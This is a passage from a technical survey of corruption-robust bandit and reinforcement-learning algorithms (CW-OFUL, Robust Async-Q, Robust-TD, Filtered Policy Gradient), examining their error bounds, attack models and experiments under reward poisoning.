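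Their own method gives each observation a weight between 0 and 1 and alternates between two steps:

1. For the current fit, choose the weights that make the weighted squared error as small as possible, while discarding only a share of order ε of the data.
2. Refit θ by weighted least squares.

The weights must also preserve almost a share 1 − ε of the data in every direction:

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ ⪰ (1 − ε) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, up to a small error

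Here ⪰ means the inequality holds along every direction. The honest observations satisfy this condition because the false ones are chosen at random. Without this condition, the first step could throw out all the rare observations because they fit badly. The method works for ε below 1/3, and a slower method based on a different kind of optimisation works for values up to 1/2.

To choose actions, the learner keeps its current predictor until a robust fit on recent rounds clearly disagrees with it. An existing reduction then turns these predictions into a bandit algorithm. With K actions, the regret in true rewards is at most of order

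σε√(K log(1/ε)) · T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. For K = 10 and the numbers above, this is about 0.5 per round before constants, although rewards range from −100 to 100. Earlier methods paid an extra factor of R.

The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can choose which rounds to corrupt. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rounds have a feature value of 1, the rest have a value of 0, and the true weight is either R or −R. An attacker who may corrupt 1% of the rewards can reverse the sign of all 100 that depend on the weight. The corrupted data for weight R then look the same as uncorrupted data for weight −R, so no algorithm can tell which weight is the true one.

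### Down-weighting uncertain observations

He and colleagues let a strong adversary choose the rounds but limit the total change to a budget C. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, is OFUL with a weighted fit. The reward of the action xₜ gets the weight

wₜ = min{ 1, α / uₜ(xₜ) }

where uₜ is the uncertainty before the reward arrives, and α is a threshold rather than a trimmed share. The weights enter both V, which becomes λI + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, and the sum of rewards. Since wₜ·uₜ(xₜ) is never above α, each unit of corruption adds at most α to the error of the fit, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty. The whole attack adds at most αC, which the learner includes in its margin:

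β = σ√( d log((1 + T/λ)/δ) ) + √λ·S + αC

He and colleagues set α = (σ√d + √λ·S)/C, where S is an upper bound on the length of θ\*. Feature vectors have length at most 1.

In the two-dimensional example, with S = 1 and C = 24, α is about 0.1. Suppose V again has entries 100 for a and 1 for b.

| | OFUL | CW-OFUL |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the next reward from a | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the first reward from b | 1 | 0.1 |
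| Estimate for b after the false reward of −9.2 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Margin for b | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Index of b | −0.2 | 7.4 |

The index of a is about 1.4 under CW-OFUL, so the learner pulls b again. It would do this even if the attacker had used all 24 units on that one reward, which would leave b with an index of 6.2. The smaller weight reduces the damage to the estimate. It also keeps the margin wide, because a reward with a weight of one tenth removes little uncertainty. However, CW-OFUL learns more slowly from uncorrupted rewards. It needs about 180 pulls of a to bring its entry in V to 100, whereas OFUL needs 99.

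With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors. This bound comes from multiplying β, which is of order √d for this α, by the sum of the uncertainties over all rounds. Rounds with full weight contribute √(dT) to that sum, and down-weighted rounds contribute d/α, or about C√d.

Earlier work kept the original weights and widened the margin by C itself, which gives a term of order dC√T. He and colleagues cite such a bound from *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021). With d = 2, T = 10,000 and C = 24, that term is 4,800, ignoring constants, compared with 48 for dC.

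No algorithm can improve on either term of the new bound by more than logarithmic factors. The term d√T is necessary even without corruption. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that dC is also necessary, using d actions with orthogonal feature vectors. If the adversary makes the best action look like the others, the learner pulls it only about once in d rounds. A strong adversary uses its budget only on those pulls, so a budget of C can hide the best action for about dC rounds.

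The formula for α requires a value for C. If the true corruption exceeds the assumed value, regret can be linear in T. He et al. show that assuming C = √T keeps regret at order d√T for any smaller attack. Against a medium adversary, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound of order d√T + d^(3/2)·C that does not require knowing C, if the contexts are independent draws or follow a fast-mixing Markov chain.

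A learner can have low regret and still treat similar actions unequally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, consider platforms that divide attention among creators or sellers. Their rule allows the platform to favour one over another only if its true expected reward is higher in that context. They construct an attack that causes unfair decisions in a constant share of rounds without changing the order of the regret, using a budget that grows at most logarithmically with T. When two sellers are almost equally good, favouring the wrong one barely reduces the platform's reward but may greatly harm the other seller.

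### Features or residuals

Like trimming, both repairs limit how much one observation can influence the fit. Chen and colleagues' weights, also like trimming, depend on how odd a reward looks, measured by its residual (the difference between the observed and predicted reward). He and colleagues' weights instead depend only on the features, so the first reward from b would get the weight 0.1 whether it was 0.8 or −9.2.

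An attacker therefore cannot increase a false reward's weight by making it look ordinary, as they could under rules based on residuals. But CW-OFUL also gives full weight to an absurd reward in a familiar direction. Lowering the next reward from a by 1,000 would shift its estimate by about 10. The cap applies to each unit of corruption, not to each reward, so the breakdown point is still zero. The theorem accounts for this through the corruption budget. In practice, a designer who knows the range of honest rewards should also clip observed rewards to that range.

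*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the weights to nonlinear reward functions. In *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), Kim, Lee and Yun adapt the weights to rewards such as clicks, whose probability is a nonlinear function of θ\*·x. They stress that down-weighting works without identifying which rewards are false.

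When rewards are clicks, an attacker can also make the algorithm keep trying a bad action by erasing that action's successes. In Kim and colleagues' example, one action succeeds half the time and the other rarely, and the attacker erases the successes of the worse action. The fitted probability of success becomes so small that the algorithm treats each further failure as almost uninformative. Its uncertainty about the action stays high, so it keeps trying it. If the action succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker with a budget of 10 can erase every success for about 200 rounds. Whether a different algorithm could avoid this extra loss is an open question.

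### Corruption and heavy tails together

CW-OFUL assumes thin-tailed noise. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, handle heavy-tailed noise as well by combining a cap on residuals with weights based on features. Their algorithm, CR-Hvt-UCB, divides each residual by a scale sₜ and applies Huber's loss to the result. The scale is at least as large as the noise level, and it also satisfies

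sₜ² ≥ C·uₜ(xₜ)/√d, up to logarithmic factors

A large scale sₜ reduces a reward's influence. Dividing by sₜ² weights the reward by about √d/(C·uₜ(xₜ)), the same weight that He and colleagues use. Huber's loss then limits the effect of extreme noise.

The noise needs a finite moment of some order q, with 1 < q ≤ 2, so its variance may be infinite. A strong adversary can change rewards by a total of C. If the noise level is bounded, the regret is at most of order

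d·T^(1/q) + d·T^(1/q − 1/2) · max(1, C)

up to logarithmic factors. For q = 2 this is d√T + dC, as for thin-tailed noise. For q = 1.4 and T = 5,000, each unit of corruption costs about six times as much, because heavier tails require a wider margin. The designer has to supply q and upper bounds on C and the noise level.

An earlier method for both problems, GAdaOFUL, needs finite variance and refits θ to all past data in every round. CR-Hvt-UCB updates its previous estimate with a single step of online mirror descent, so the computation per round doesn't grow with the number of past rewards. Tani and Futami compared the two methods, averaging over ten runs of 5,000 rounds, with 20 random actions per round and d = 10. The attacker reversed the sign of expected rewards until it had used a budget of 100. With finite variance, the two methods had similar regret, but CR-Hvt-UCB was several orders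 of magnitude faster. With infinite variance, GAdaOFUL's regret was almost linear even without an attack, while CR-Hvt-UCB's grew sublinearly.

The theorem is not very informative about runs of this length. For d = 10, T = 5,000 and q = 2, its formula sets β to about 30,000, although expected rewards lie between −1 and 1. A learner using that value would explore almost all the time.

### When the true rewards also change

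In an adversarial linear bandit, θ may change in every round, and the learner competes with the best single action in hindsight. A deterministic rule such as OFUL is too predictable here, so the learner draws actions at random and estimates the rewards of all actions from the one it observes. A strong adversary can exploit this by corrupting only rare draws. Liu and colleagues limited the damage with a special sampling scheme, but the resulting bound is of order √(d³T) + dC. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses* (Cheng, Hatano and Takimoto, 2026) studies a related problem in which a total budget limits perturbations made after the learner acts.

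Di and Gu redesign the estimator itself. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, computes a radius rᵢ for each action before the draw. If the learner draws action j and observes the reward y, the basic estimate for action i is

( xᵢᵀG⁻¹xⱼ / rⱼ ) · y, where G = Σₗ (pₗ/rₗ) xₗxₗᵀ

and pₗ is the probability of drawing action l. Without corruption, this estimate is correct on average. After a further correction, a change of c in the observed reward moves the estimate for action i by at most 3rᵢ|c|, whichever action the learner drew.

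A rarely drawn action can still have a large radius, so the shift may not be small, but the learner can bound it in advance. Because the radii never shrink, the whole attack can lower the total estimate for action i by at most 3C times that action's final radius. The algorithm gives each action a bonus that covers this reduction and the sampling error, much as CW-OFUL includes αC in its margin.

For K actions and a known C, the regret is at most of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound. For an infinite, bounded set of actions, Di and Gu apply the algorithm to a fine grid and obtain d√T + dC, which improves the first term of Liu and colleagues' bound by a factor of √d. This result is mainly theoretical, because with d = 10 and T = 10,000, Di and Gu's bound on the grid's size is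 about 10⁴³ actions. Finding an efficient algorithm with the same regret is an open problem.

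## Robust value updates in reinforcement learning

Q-learning updates its value estimates using both observed rewards and the estimated values of later states, so errors from false rewards can spread to earlier states, unlike in a bandit, where each arm is estimated separately. Robust versions of Q-learning replace each observed reward with a robust estimate of the mean reward and keep the rest of the update. Their guarantees bound the error of the learned Q-values rather than regret, because the data come from a simulator or a fixed policy.

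### Learning the values of a different problem

If a constant share of the rewards is falsified, ordinary Q-learning converges to the Q-values of a problem with the resulting mean rewards. Maity and Mitra (2024) give an example in which this reverses the agent's choice.

In their example, an agent can go left or right in one state. Going left always gives a reward of d and going right always gives −d. Both actions have the same prospects afterwards, so the agent should go left. With probability ε, an attacker replaces the reward with −F for left and +F for right, where

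F = ( (2 − ε)d + κ ) / ε

and κ is any positive number. With d = 1, ε = 0.1 and κ = 1, F is 29, and the observed means are:

- left: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 29 = −2
- right: −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 29 = +2

If the future after either action is worth 0.8, the true Q-values are 1.8 for left and −0.2 for right, but the agent learns −1.2 and 2.8. It therefore goes right, and on every visit loses 2 in true reward compared with going left. An attacker that can falsify only 5% of the rewards gets the same result with F = 59. The error in each Q-value is 2d + κ, which the attacker can make as large as it likes.

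### When a median or clipping is enough

Every honest reward in this example is 1 for left and −1 for right. As long as most rewards for an action are honest, the middle value is one of them, so the median equals the true mean. Maity and Mitra (2026) point out that Q-learning with these medians then behaves as if there were no attack. With ε = 0.1, the chance that at least half of an action's first 20 rewards are false is about 7 in a million.

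Using the median works in games and simulators where an action in a given state always gives the same reward. If unmanipulated rewards vary, the median can be far from the mean, as it is for ad clicks.

Clipping also stops the attack if the designer knows that honest rewards lie between −1 and 1. A false reward of −29 then counts as −1, so the observed means are 0.8 for left and −0.8 for right. In general, false rewards shift a clipped mean by at most ε times the width of the range. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* proves a bound of this order, plus sampling error. When the range is narrow, this bound is better than the σ√ε that a trimmed mean guarantees for rewards with standard deviation σ. But no clipping threshold is safe if honest rewards are unbounded. The algorithms below need only a finite variance and a bound on the mean rewards, and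 one variant works without knowing either.

### Trimming the reward history

Maity and Mitra's 2024 algorithm, ε-Robust Q-learning, assumes a simulator that supplies a new reward and next state for every state-action pair in every iteration. The learner keeps all past rewards for each pair. In each iteration, it computes Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean of these rewards, clips the result to a threshold, and uses it in place of the new reward in the Q-learning update.

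Ordinary Q-learning uses each reward once and relies on small step sizes to average out the noise. Here the learner averages the rewards before the update, so a single false reward has little effect. The update still uses the value of the next state directly, one sample at a time.

Maity and Mitra prove that for ε below 1/16 the lasting error in any Q-value is at most of order r√ε/(1 − γ), where r bounds both the size of the mean rewards and the standard deviation of the rewards. The bound holds even if the attacker chooses which iterations to corrupt. The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because a Q-value adds up rewards over many steps. If every mean reward is off by 0.1 in the same direction and γ = 0.9, every Q-value is off by 1.

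### Robust Async-Q, step by step

Most agents do not have such a simulator. They observe one state-action pair at a time and visit some pairs much less often than others. Maity and Mitra designed Robust Async-Q for this setting. They use Huber's contamination model and assume that a fixed policy chooses the actions and sometimes tries every action in every state. The algorithm starts with all Q-values at 0 and an empty list of rewards for each pair. At each step t, it does the following:

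1. Observe the state s, the action a, the next state s′ and a reward that may be false.
2. Add the reward to the list for (s, a).
3. Compute the trimmed mean r̂ of this list, allowing a failure probability of δ₁ = δ/(4T).
4. If |r̂| is above a threshold Gₜ, set r̂ to 0.
5. Update Q(s, a) and leave all other Q-values unchanged:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r̂ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here T is the total number of steps and δ is the failure probability for the whole run. The failure probability for each trimmed mean is much smaller because the algorithm computes one at every step. The step size is α = log T/(λ_min(1 − γ)T), where λ_min is the share of steps the agent spends on its least-visited pair.

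The threshold is 0 during a burn-in period of

(104 / (3λ_min)) · log( 8 · states · actions · T / δ₁ )

steps. In this period step 4 turns every estimate into 0, so the Q-values stay at 0 while the lists fill up. Afterwards the threshold is

Gₜ = cσ( √( 4 log(8/δ₁) / (3λ_min t) ) + √ε ) + B

where σ bounds the standard deviation of honest rewards, B is the larger of σ and the bound on the mean rewards, and c is a constant of about 100. The part in front of B is the error that the trimmed mean could have at this point if its guarantee holds. A valid estimate therefore always passes, and the threshold shrinks as the lists grow.

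### Why trimming alone is not enough

A trimmed mean is unreliable when a state-action pair has only a few recorded rewards. If each reward is independently false with probability ε = 0.1, the chance that at least two of a pair's first three rewards are false is 2.8%. Among 250 pairs, this happens to about seven, and an attacker can set the estimates for those pairs to any value.

One such estimate can affect the learner for a long time. Suppose a problem has 25 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.7 and ten million steps, and the agent visits all 250 state-action pairs equally often, so λ_min = 0.004. The step size is then 0.0013, and an estimate of one billion raises a pair's Q-value by 1.3 million in a single update. Even if all later estimates are correct, this error takes about 10,000 more visits to that pair to fade. Meanwhile, the updates for earlier states use the inflated value.

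Longer lists make such failures very unlikely but not impossible, because the guarantee for the trimmed mean holds only with high probability. The randomness of the next state also adds noise to each update, in proportion to the size of the Q-values. To bound the total effect of this noise in their proof, Maity and Mitra need a limit on the Q-values that always holds. The threshold ensures that no Q-value exceeds 3cB/(1 − γ).

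The trimmed-mean guarantees hold in a run with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and when they do, the threshold never changes an estimate after the burn-in. The trimmed mean normally does the filtering, and the threshold limits the damage when the trimmed mean fails.

The formulas give very conservative settings in practice. Suppose mean rewards in the 250-pair problem lie between 0 and 10, their variance is at most 10, and ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The burn-in then takes about 383,000 steps. The threshold starts at 86 and falls to 50 by the end of the run, so it only catches estimates far outside the plausible range. Until a pair has about 8,800 rewards, the trimming rule in the proof would cut more than half of them at each end, which is impossible. Reaching that number takes 2.2 million steps, long after the burn-in ends. Anyone using the algorithm therefore has to trim less than the theorem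 prescribes.

### The error bound, term by term

With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any Q-value after T steps is at most the sum of three terms, where the last two leave out constants:

- **Initial error:** the largest error at the start, divided by T.
- **Sampling error:** B log T / ( λ_min^(3/2) (1 − γ)^(5/2) ) · √( log(states · actions · T/δ) / T )
- **Corruption error:** σ√ε / ( λ_min(1 − γ) )

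The sampling error falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, as it does for ordinary Q-learning without an attack. Only the corruption error remains in the long run, and it does not depend on the size of the false rewards. An attacker therefore gains nothing by replacing −1,000 with −1,000,000.

In the 250-pair problem, the corruption term is about 263 even without its constant, mostly because λ_min multiplies it by 250. True Q-values there lie between 0 and 33, so an algorithm that estimated every Q-value as 0 would satisfy the bound.

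Maity and Mitra attribute this factor to the lack of data on rarely visited pairs, which makes their rewards easier to poison. The proof suggests a less worrying explanation, because it includes the error in the reward estimate at every step of the run, although that error enters a pair's Q-value only when the agent visits the pair. Old errors fade slowly from the Q-value of a rarely visited pair, but new ones also enter it rarely, so the two effects should roughly cancel.

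### An error no learner can avoid

Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound on the error. For every learner, there is a problem and an attack for which some Q-value is wrong by at least σ√ε/(8(1 − γ)) with probability at least 1/4, however long the run lasts. The proof uses two problems that look identical under attack.

Each problem has one state and one action. In problem A, the honest reward is σ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1 − ε)) and 0 otherwise. Problem B is the same except that the rare reward is −σ/√ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.04, the rare reward is 5 in A and −5 in B, and it occurs in about 1% of steps. The attacker adds false rewards of 5, 0 and −5 in proportions that hide the difference:

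| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean reward | 0.052 | −0.052 |
| True Q-value, γ = 0.9 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| False rewards: share of 5, 0 and −5 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Observed rewards: share of 5, 0 and −5 | 2%, 96%, 2% | 2%, 96%, 2% |

The learner receives the same data in both problems, so it returns the same estimate and is wrong by at least 0.52 in one of them. The argument is the same as for estimating a mean, except that the agent receives the uncertain reward at every step, which multiplies the error by 1/(1 − γ). A simulator that provides data on every pair in every round would not help.

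Problems A and B each have only one action, so the learner cannot choose wrongly. If we add a second action that always gives a reward of 0, the first action is better in A and worse in B, and no learner can choose correctly in both. However, errors in the Q-values are harmless if they are less than half the gap between the values of the best and next-best actions in every state, because the agent still ranks the best action first.

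The lower bound does not contain λ_min. In the 250-pair problem it is only about 0.13, compared with 263 for the upper bound.

### Updating once per batch

The batching paper, also by Maity and Mitra, closes this gap with an algorithm called BR-Async-Q. It divides the run into epochs and keeps the Q-table fixed within each one. For every state-action pair, the learner collects the observed rewards and the values maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) of the observed next states. At the end of the epoch, it computes a robust average of each list and updates the whole table once. A run of T steps needs only on the order of log T epochs (log T is about 16 for ten million steps), so each update can use a lot of data.

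The batching paper proves that the corruption error is then of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) when only rewards are false, which matches the lower bound. This is about 1 in the 250-pair problem, ignoring constant factors. Maity and Mitra attribute the improvement to the lower variance of batched updates.

BR-Async-Q also handles false observations of the next state, such as those from a faulty position sensor. Their effect is easier to bound than that of false rewards, because the attacker can only make the learner use the value of another state in the table. If a share ε of the observations is false, the average value of the observed next states is off by at most ε times the difference between the highest and lowest state values in the table.

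### Unknown reward sizes and correlated data

The threshold in Robust Async-Q requires bounds on the mean and variance of honest rewards. A variant called Robust Async-RAQ replaces both bounds with tᵖ, where t is the current step and p is a whole number chosen by the designer. Because t keeps growing, tᵖ eventually exceeds any fixed bound. If the true bound is 1,000 and p = 5, tᵖ exceeds it at the fourth step. Maity and Mitra suggest values of p between 5 and 10, and prove nearly the same error bound for this variant as for Robust Async-Q.

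However, this threshold offers little practical protection because it would accept almost any estimate. With p = 5, it is about 10³³ at the end of the burn-in in the 250-pair problem. The proof therefore requires failures of the trimmed mean to be extremely unlikely, which means using a much smaller δ₁. This lengthens the burn-in from about 383,000 to 2.2 million steps, and the trimming rule then needs about 11 times as many rewards per pair. A rough bound on honest rewards is therefore useful even if it is ten times too high. Both versions also need an upper bound on ε and a value for λ_min.

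The analysis so far treats the visited states as independent draws, but in a real run each state depends on the one before. Maity and Mitra handle this by using only every τ-th observation. The spacing τ is about log₂(2T/δ) times the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the current state barely depends on the starting state. For ten million steps and a mixing time of 10, the learner keeps one observation in 290. This increases the sampling error by a factor of √τ, or about 17, but leaves the corruption error unchanged.

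### Experiments with Robust Async-Q

In their main experiment, which used the 250-pair problem, Maity and Mitra added −10,000 to each reward with a probability of up to 1% and averaged the results over 100 runs. Ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while Robust Async-Q settled near the true Q-values. In a separate test without an attacker, heavy-tailed rewards also disrupted ordinary Q-learning, but the robust version remained stable.

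The attack in this experiment is large, but it lowers every mean reward by the same amount, 100. This lowers every Q-value by 333 in the long run, so the ranking of the actions would stay the same. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm recovers accurate values, but not that it protects the agent's choices.

Three tests on standard small games are more informative because the attacker falsifies only the rewards that matter most:

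- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a frozen grid to reach a goal. The attacker sometimes replaces the reward of 1 for reaching it with a penalty of up to a billion.
- In CliffWalking, stepping off a cliff costs 100. The attacker sometimes reports a reward of up to +100,000 instead.
- In Taxi, the attacker sometimes replaces the reward of 20 for delivering a passenger with a penalty of up to a million.

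The probability of a false reward was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. At 0.1, a false reward of 100,000 makes a fall off the cliff look worth +9,910 on average, so a bad action looks good, as in the flipped-action example. The total reward during training can then rise while the agent gets worse, so Maity and Mitra tested the learned policy in an uncorrupted copy of the game, where the best possible score is −13. They report that the robust versions stayed close to the correct values in all three games and that ordinary Q-learning did not.

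These runs cannot have used the theorem's trimming rule, which at ε = 0.1 would cut 120% of the rewards from each end. They also compare the robust method only with ordinary Q-learning. Clipping rewards to CliffWalking's normal range, from −100 to 0, would turn the false reward of +100,000 into 0, and the mean reward for falling off the cliff would be −90. The tests therefore show that a robust estimate works, but not that this game needs anything more complicated than clipping.

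### Robust-TD: many states and a fixed policy

A table with a list of rewards for each pair is impractical if there are millions of states. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study a simpler task in such problems, which is to estimate how good a given policy is without trying to improve it. They describe each state s by a vector φ(s) of K features and estimate its value as θ·φ(s), as in a linear bandit. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts the K weights in θ after each step:

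θ ← θ + α · [ r + γ θ·φ(s′) − θ·φ(s) ] · φ(s)

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate for s and a new one based on the reward r and the next state. With false rewards, the weights converge to (1 − ε) times the correct weights plus ε times a vector that the attacker controls. The attacker can make the learner converge to any weights by choosing large enough false rewards.

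The reward affects this update only through the product r·φ(s). Robust-TD replaces that product with a robust estimate of its long-run average, computed separately for each feature. A robust average of the rewards alone would not be enough, because it would not capture which features go with high rewards.

The estimator is a median of means adapted to correlated data. It keeps only every τ-th observation and divides these into blocks, whose number is at least 12ε times the number of observations kept. With ε = 0.01, a block contains at most eight observations, and on average false rewards affect no more than about one block in twelve. Because the blocks stay small as data accumulates, the breakdown point does not fall as it does for a median of means with a fixed number of blocks. As in Robust Async-Q, the learner waits through a burn-in period and then sets any estimate above a threshold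 to 0.

Maity and Mitra prove that the expected squared error of the weights is at most of order

τ′σ²K / ( ω²(1 − γ)²T ) + εσ²K / ( ω²(1 − γ)² )

up to logarithms, where τ′ is a mixing time and σ is now large enough to bound the rewards' mean and spread and the size of the correct weights. The number ω measures how much data the agent collects in the least-covered direction of the feature space. If every state has its own feature, ω is the share of time spent in the least-visited state.

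The second term is proportional to ε, while the bounds for Q-learning contain √ε. The two agree because this bound is for the squared error. With ε = 0.01, a squared error of order 0.01 means an error of order 0.1, which is √ε. Maity and Mitra's lower bound on the unsquared error for this task is σ√ε/(1 − γ), up to a constant, and is based on the same pair of indistinguishable problems. The abstract of the 2024 paper on Q-learning also mentions an error of O(ε), but the paper's theorem has √ε. An unsquared error of order ε is possible only under stronger assumptions, such as a known range for honest rewards.

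The lower bound does not contain ω, and it is not known whether the factor 1/ω² is necessary. With 100 equally common states and one feature for each, this factor multiplies the squared error by 10,000.

In the simulations, a policy moved through 100 states with K = 10, γ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 5. The attacker added 100,000 to the reward with probability 0.001. This raised the average reward by 100 and the apparent value of every state by 200, although no true value was above 10. Ordinary TD learning fluctuated widely with a constant step size and converged to the wrong weights with a decreasing one. Robust-TD came close to the correct weights for each ε tested.

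| Algorithm | Source of data | False data | Lasting error, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-Robust Q-learning (2024) | Simulator, all pairs in every iteration | Rewards; attacker chooses the iterations | r√ε/(1 − γ) |
| Robust-TD (2025) | One run under the policy to be evaluated | Rewards, at random times | σ√(εK)/(ω(1 − γ)) |
| Robust Async-Q (2026) | One run under a fixed policy | Rewards, at random times | σ√ε/(λ_min(1 − γ)) |
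| BR-Async-Q (2026) | Independent draws of states, actions from a fixed policy | Rewards and next states, at random times | σ√ε/(1 − γ) if only rewards are false |

### What the guarantees leave out

None of these theorems covers deep networks. The Q-learning results need a table, and Robust-TD needs a fixed set of features. An agent that learns from camera images almost never sees the same state twice, so it has no list of rewards for each state to trim. Maity and Mitra name function approximation as future work for their Q-learning algorithm.

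The reward lists also take memory and computing time. In the 250-pair problem, ordinary Q-learning stores 250 numbers, while Robust Async-Q stores up to ten million rewards and computes a new trimmed mean at every step. BR-Async-Q can empty its lists after each epoch, but it has so few epochs that each still contains a large part of the run. Maity and Mitra suggest estimators that process rewards one at a time without storing them.

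Robust Async-Q and Robust-TD assume that the learner observes every state correctly. BR-Async-Q allows false next states but still assumes that the learner can match each reward to the state and action that produced it.

The most important omission is exploration, because all the guarantees for a single run assume that the policy keeps visiting every state-action pair at a steady rate, whatever the Q-values are. If an agent mostly follows its own Q-values, the reward lists for actions that look bad stop growing. No theorem covers the FrozenLake agents in the experiments, which chose their actions this way with some random exploration.

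The random timing of the corruption matters just as much. In the 250-pair problem, an attacker who could choose which 1% of the rewards to falsify could replace every reward for two of the pairs. The trimmed mean would then have no true rewards for those pairs, and any false value up to 50 would still pass the threshold.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* by Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2021) and *A model selection approach for corruption robust reinforcement learning* by Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) let the learner choose its own actions in episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent plays many rounds of fixed length. Like the bandit algorithms, their algorithms use confidence bounds or eliminate actions. The attacker can falsify transitions as well as rewards and choose when to do so, but the total amount of corruption is limited, as in the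 budget model for bandits. The regret bounds grow with this amount.

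## Robust policy gradients, from control tasks to language models

Unlike the robust versions of Q-learning, policy gradient methods don't need a list of rewards for every state. False rewards distort their estimate of which direction improves the policy. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) protects that estimate with an algorithm called Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG). FPG is designed for an attacker that sees every action and its outcome, and can replace the reward and the next state with anything. The attacker chooses which episodes to corrupt, up to a share ε of the total.

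### Filtering the episodes before each update

FPG builds on natural policy gradient (NPG). In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a vector φ(s, a) describes each state and action, and the policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)). One iteration has three steps:

1. Run M episodes with the current policy. Each gives the features xᵢ of one state-action pair and the total reward yᵢ that followed it.
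2. Fit a linear prediction w·x of the total rewards by least squares.
3. Replace θ with θ + ηw, where η is the step size.

Actions with a high predicted reward then become more frequent. Corrupted episodes can influence the policy only through the regression in step 2, so FPG replaces this step with SEVER, an outlier-removing procedure from robust statistics:

1. Fit w to the remaining episodes by least squares.
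2. For each episode, compute the gradient of its squared error, −2(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most. An episode's score is the square of its component in that direction.
4. If the average score is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a random number between 0 and the highest score, remove all episodes that score at least that much, and start again.

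SEVER's scores depend on both the residual and the features, because the gradient is their product, whereas the weights in CW-OFUL depend only on the features. False episodes can move the fit far only by pulling it in a common direction, which gives them high scores.

Suppose the regression has a single feature that always equals 1, so it just computes a mean. Of 100 episodes, 99 are honest, with total rewards between 0 and 2 that average 1, and one is false, with a total reward of −63. The first fit gives 0.36. SEVER removes the false episode because it has the highest score. An honest episode is at most 1.64 from the fit, compared with 63.36 for the false one, so an honest episode's chance of removal in that round is at most (1.64/63.36)², or about 0.07%.

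### What the ε^¼ guarantee is worth

With enough episodes, SEVER's squared prediction error is at most of order √ε, even if false rewards are unbounded. The policy's shortfall in value compared with the best policy grows with the square root of that error, which gives ε^¼. In full, Zhang and colleagues bound the shortfall by order

√( Kκ(W² + σW) / (1 − γ)⁴ ) · ε^¼

up to logarithms. K is the number of actions, W limits the length of w, σ is the standard deviation of honest rewards, and κ measures how well the starting states and actions cover what the best policy needs. The designer doesn't have to know ε.

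Halving the bound requires a 16-fold reduction in ε. The bound is also very loose. With two actions, κ = 1, W = 10, σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is about 470, ignoring constant factors, although the values of any two policies differ by at most 10. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below ε/(2(1 − γ)), which is 0.05 here. They leave open how far a better algorithm could narrow the gap between the two bounds.

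Unmodified NPG has a shortfall of order √ε if false rewards stay between 0 and 1. When honest rewards have a known range, clipping rewards to that range may therefore be enough, as it was for Q-learning.

Both results assume that episodes can start from states and actions that cover the problem well, so the learner has little exploring to do. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that explores by itself and faces bounded false rewards. Its bound is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01 this is about 52, so the guarantee is weak when the agent has to find the good states itself.

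### Tests on simulated robots

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues added SEVER to TRPO, a relative of NPG that trains neural networks. They used six tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of a robot. In 1% of the episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by δ. The researchers tried seven values of δ from 1 to 64, chose the most damaging one for each algorithm, and repeated each experiment three times.

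With δ = 64, ordinary TRPO failed completely in all six tasks, while FPG did about as well as TRPO does without an attack. In Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO still learned normally when δ was 1, 2 or 4, and FPG learned normally at every δ tested. The filter found more of the false episodes as δ grew, because larger rewards stand out more.

At δ = 64 the average reward is 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35 times the true one, so the average update still points in the right direction. TRPO probably fails because the share of false episodes varies from batch to batch. If 2% of the episodes in a batch are false, the factor is 0.98 − 1.28 = −0.3 and the update reverses. At δ = 100 even the average is slightly negative. In a separate demonstration at that strength, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backward, while one trained with FPG ran forward.

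The attacker in these tests could choose only the size of its false rewards and did not try to keep them just small enough to pass the filter. SEVER also needs a matrix with one row per sample and one column per network parameter. With 10,000 samples and a million parameters, the matrix has ten billion entries, and Zhang and colleagues name its size as an obstacle for large networks.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

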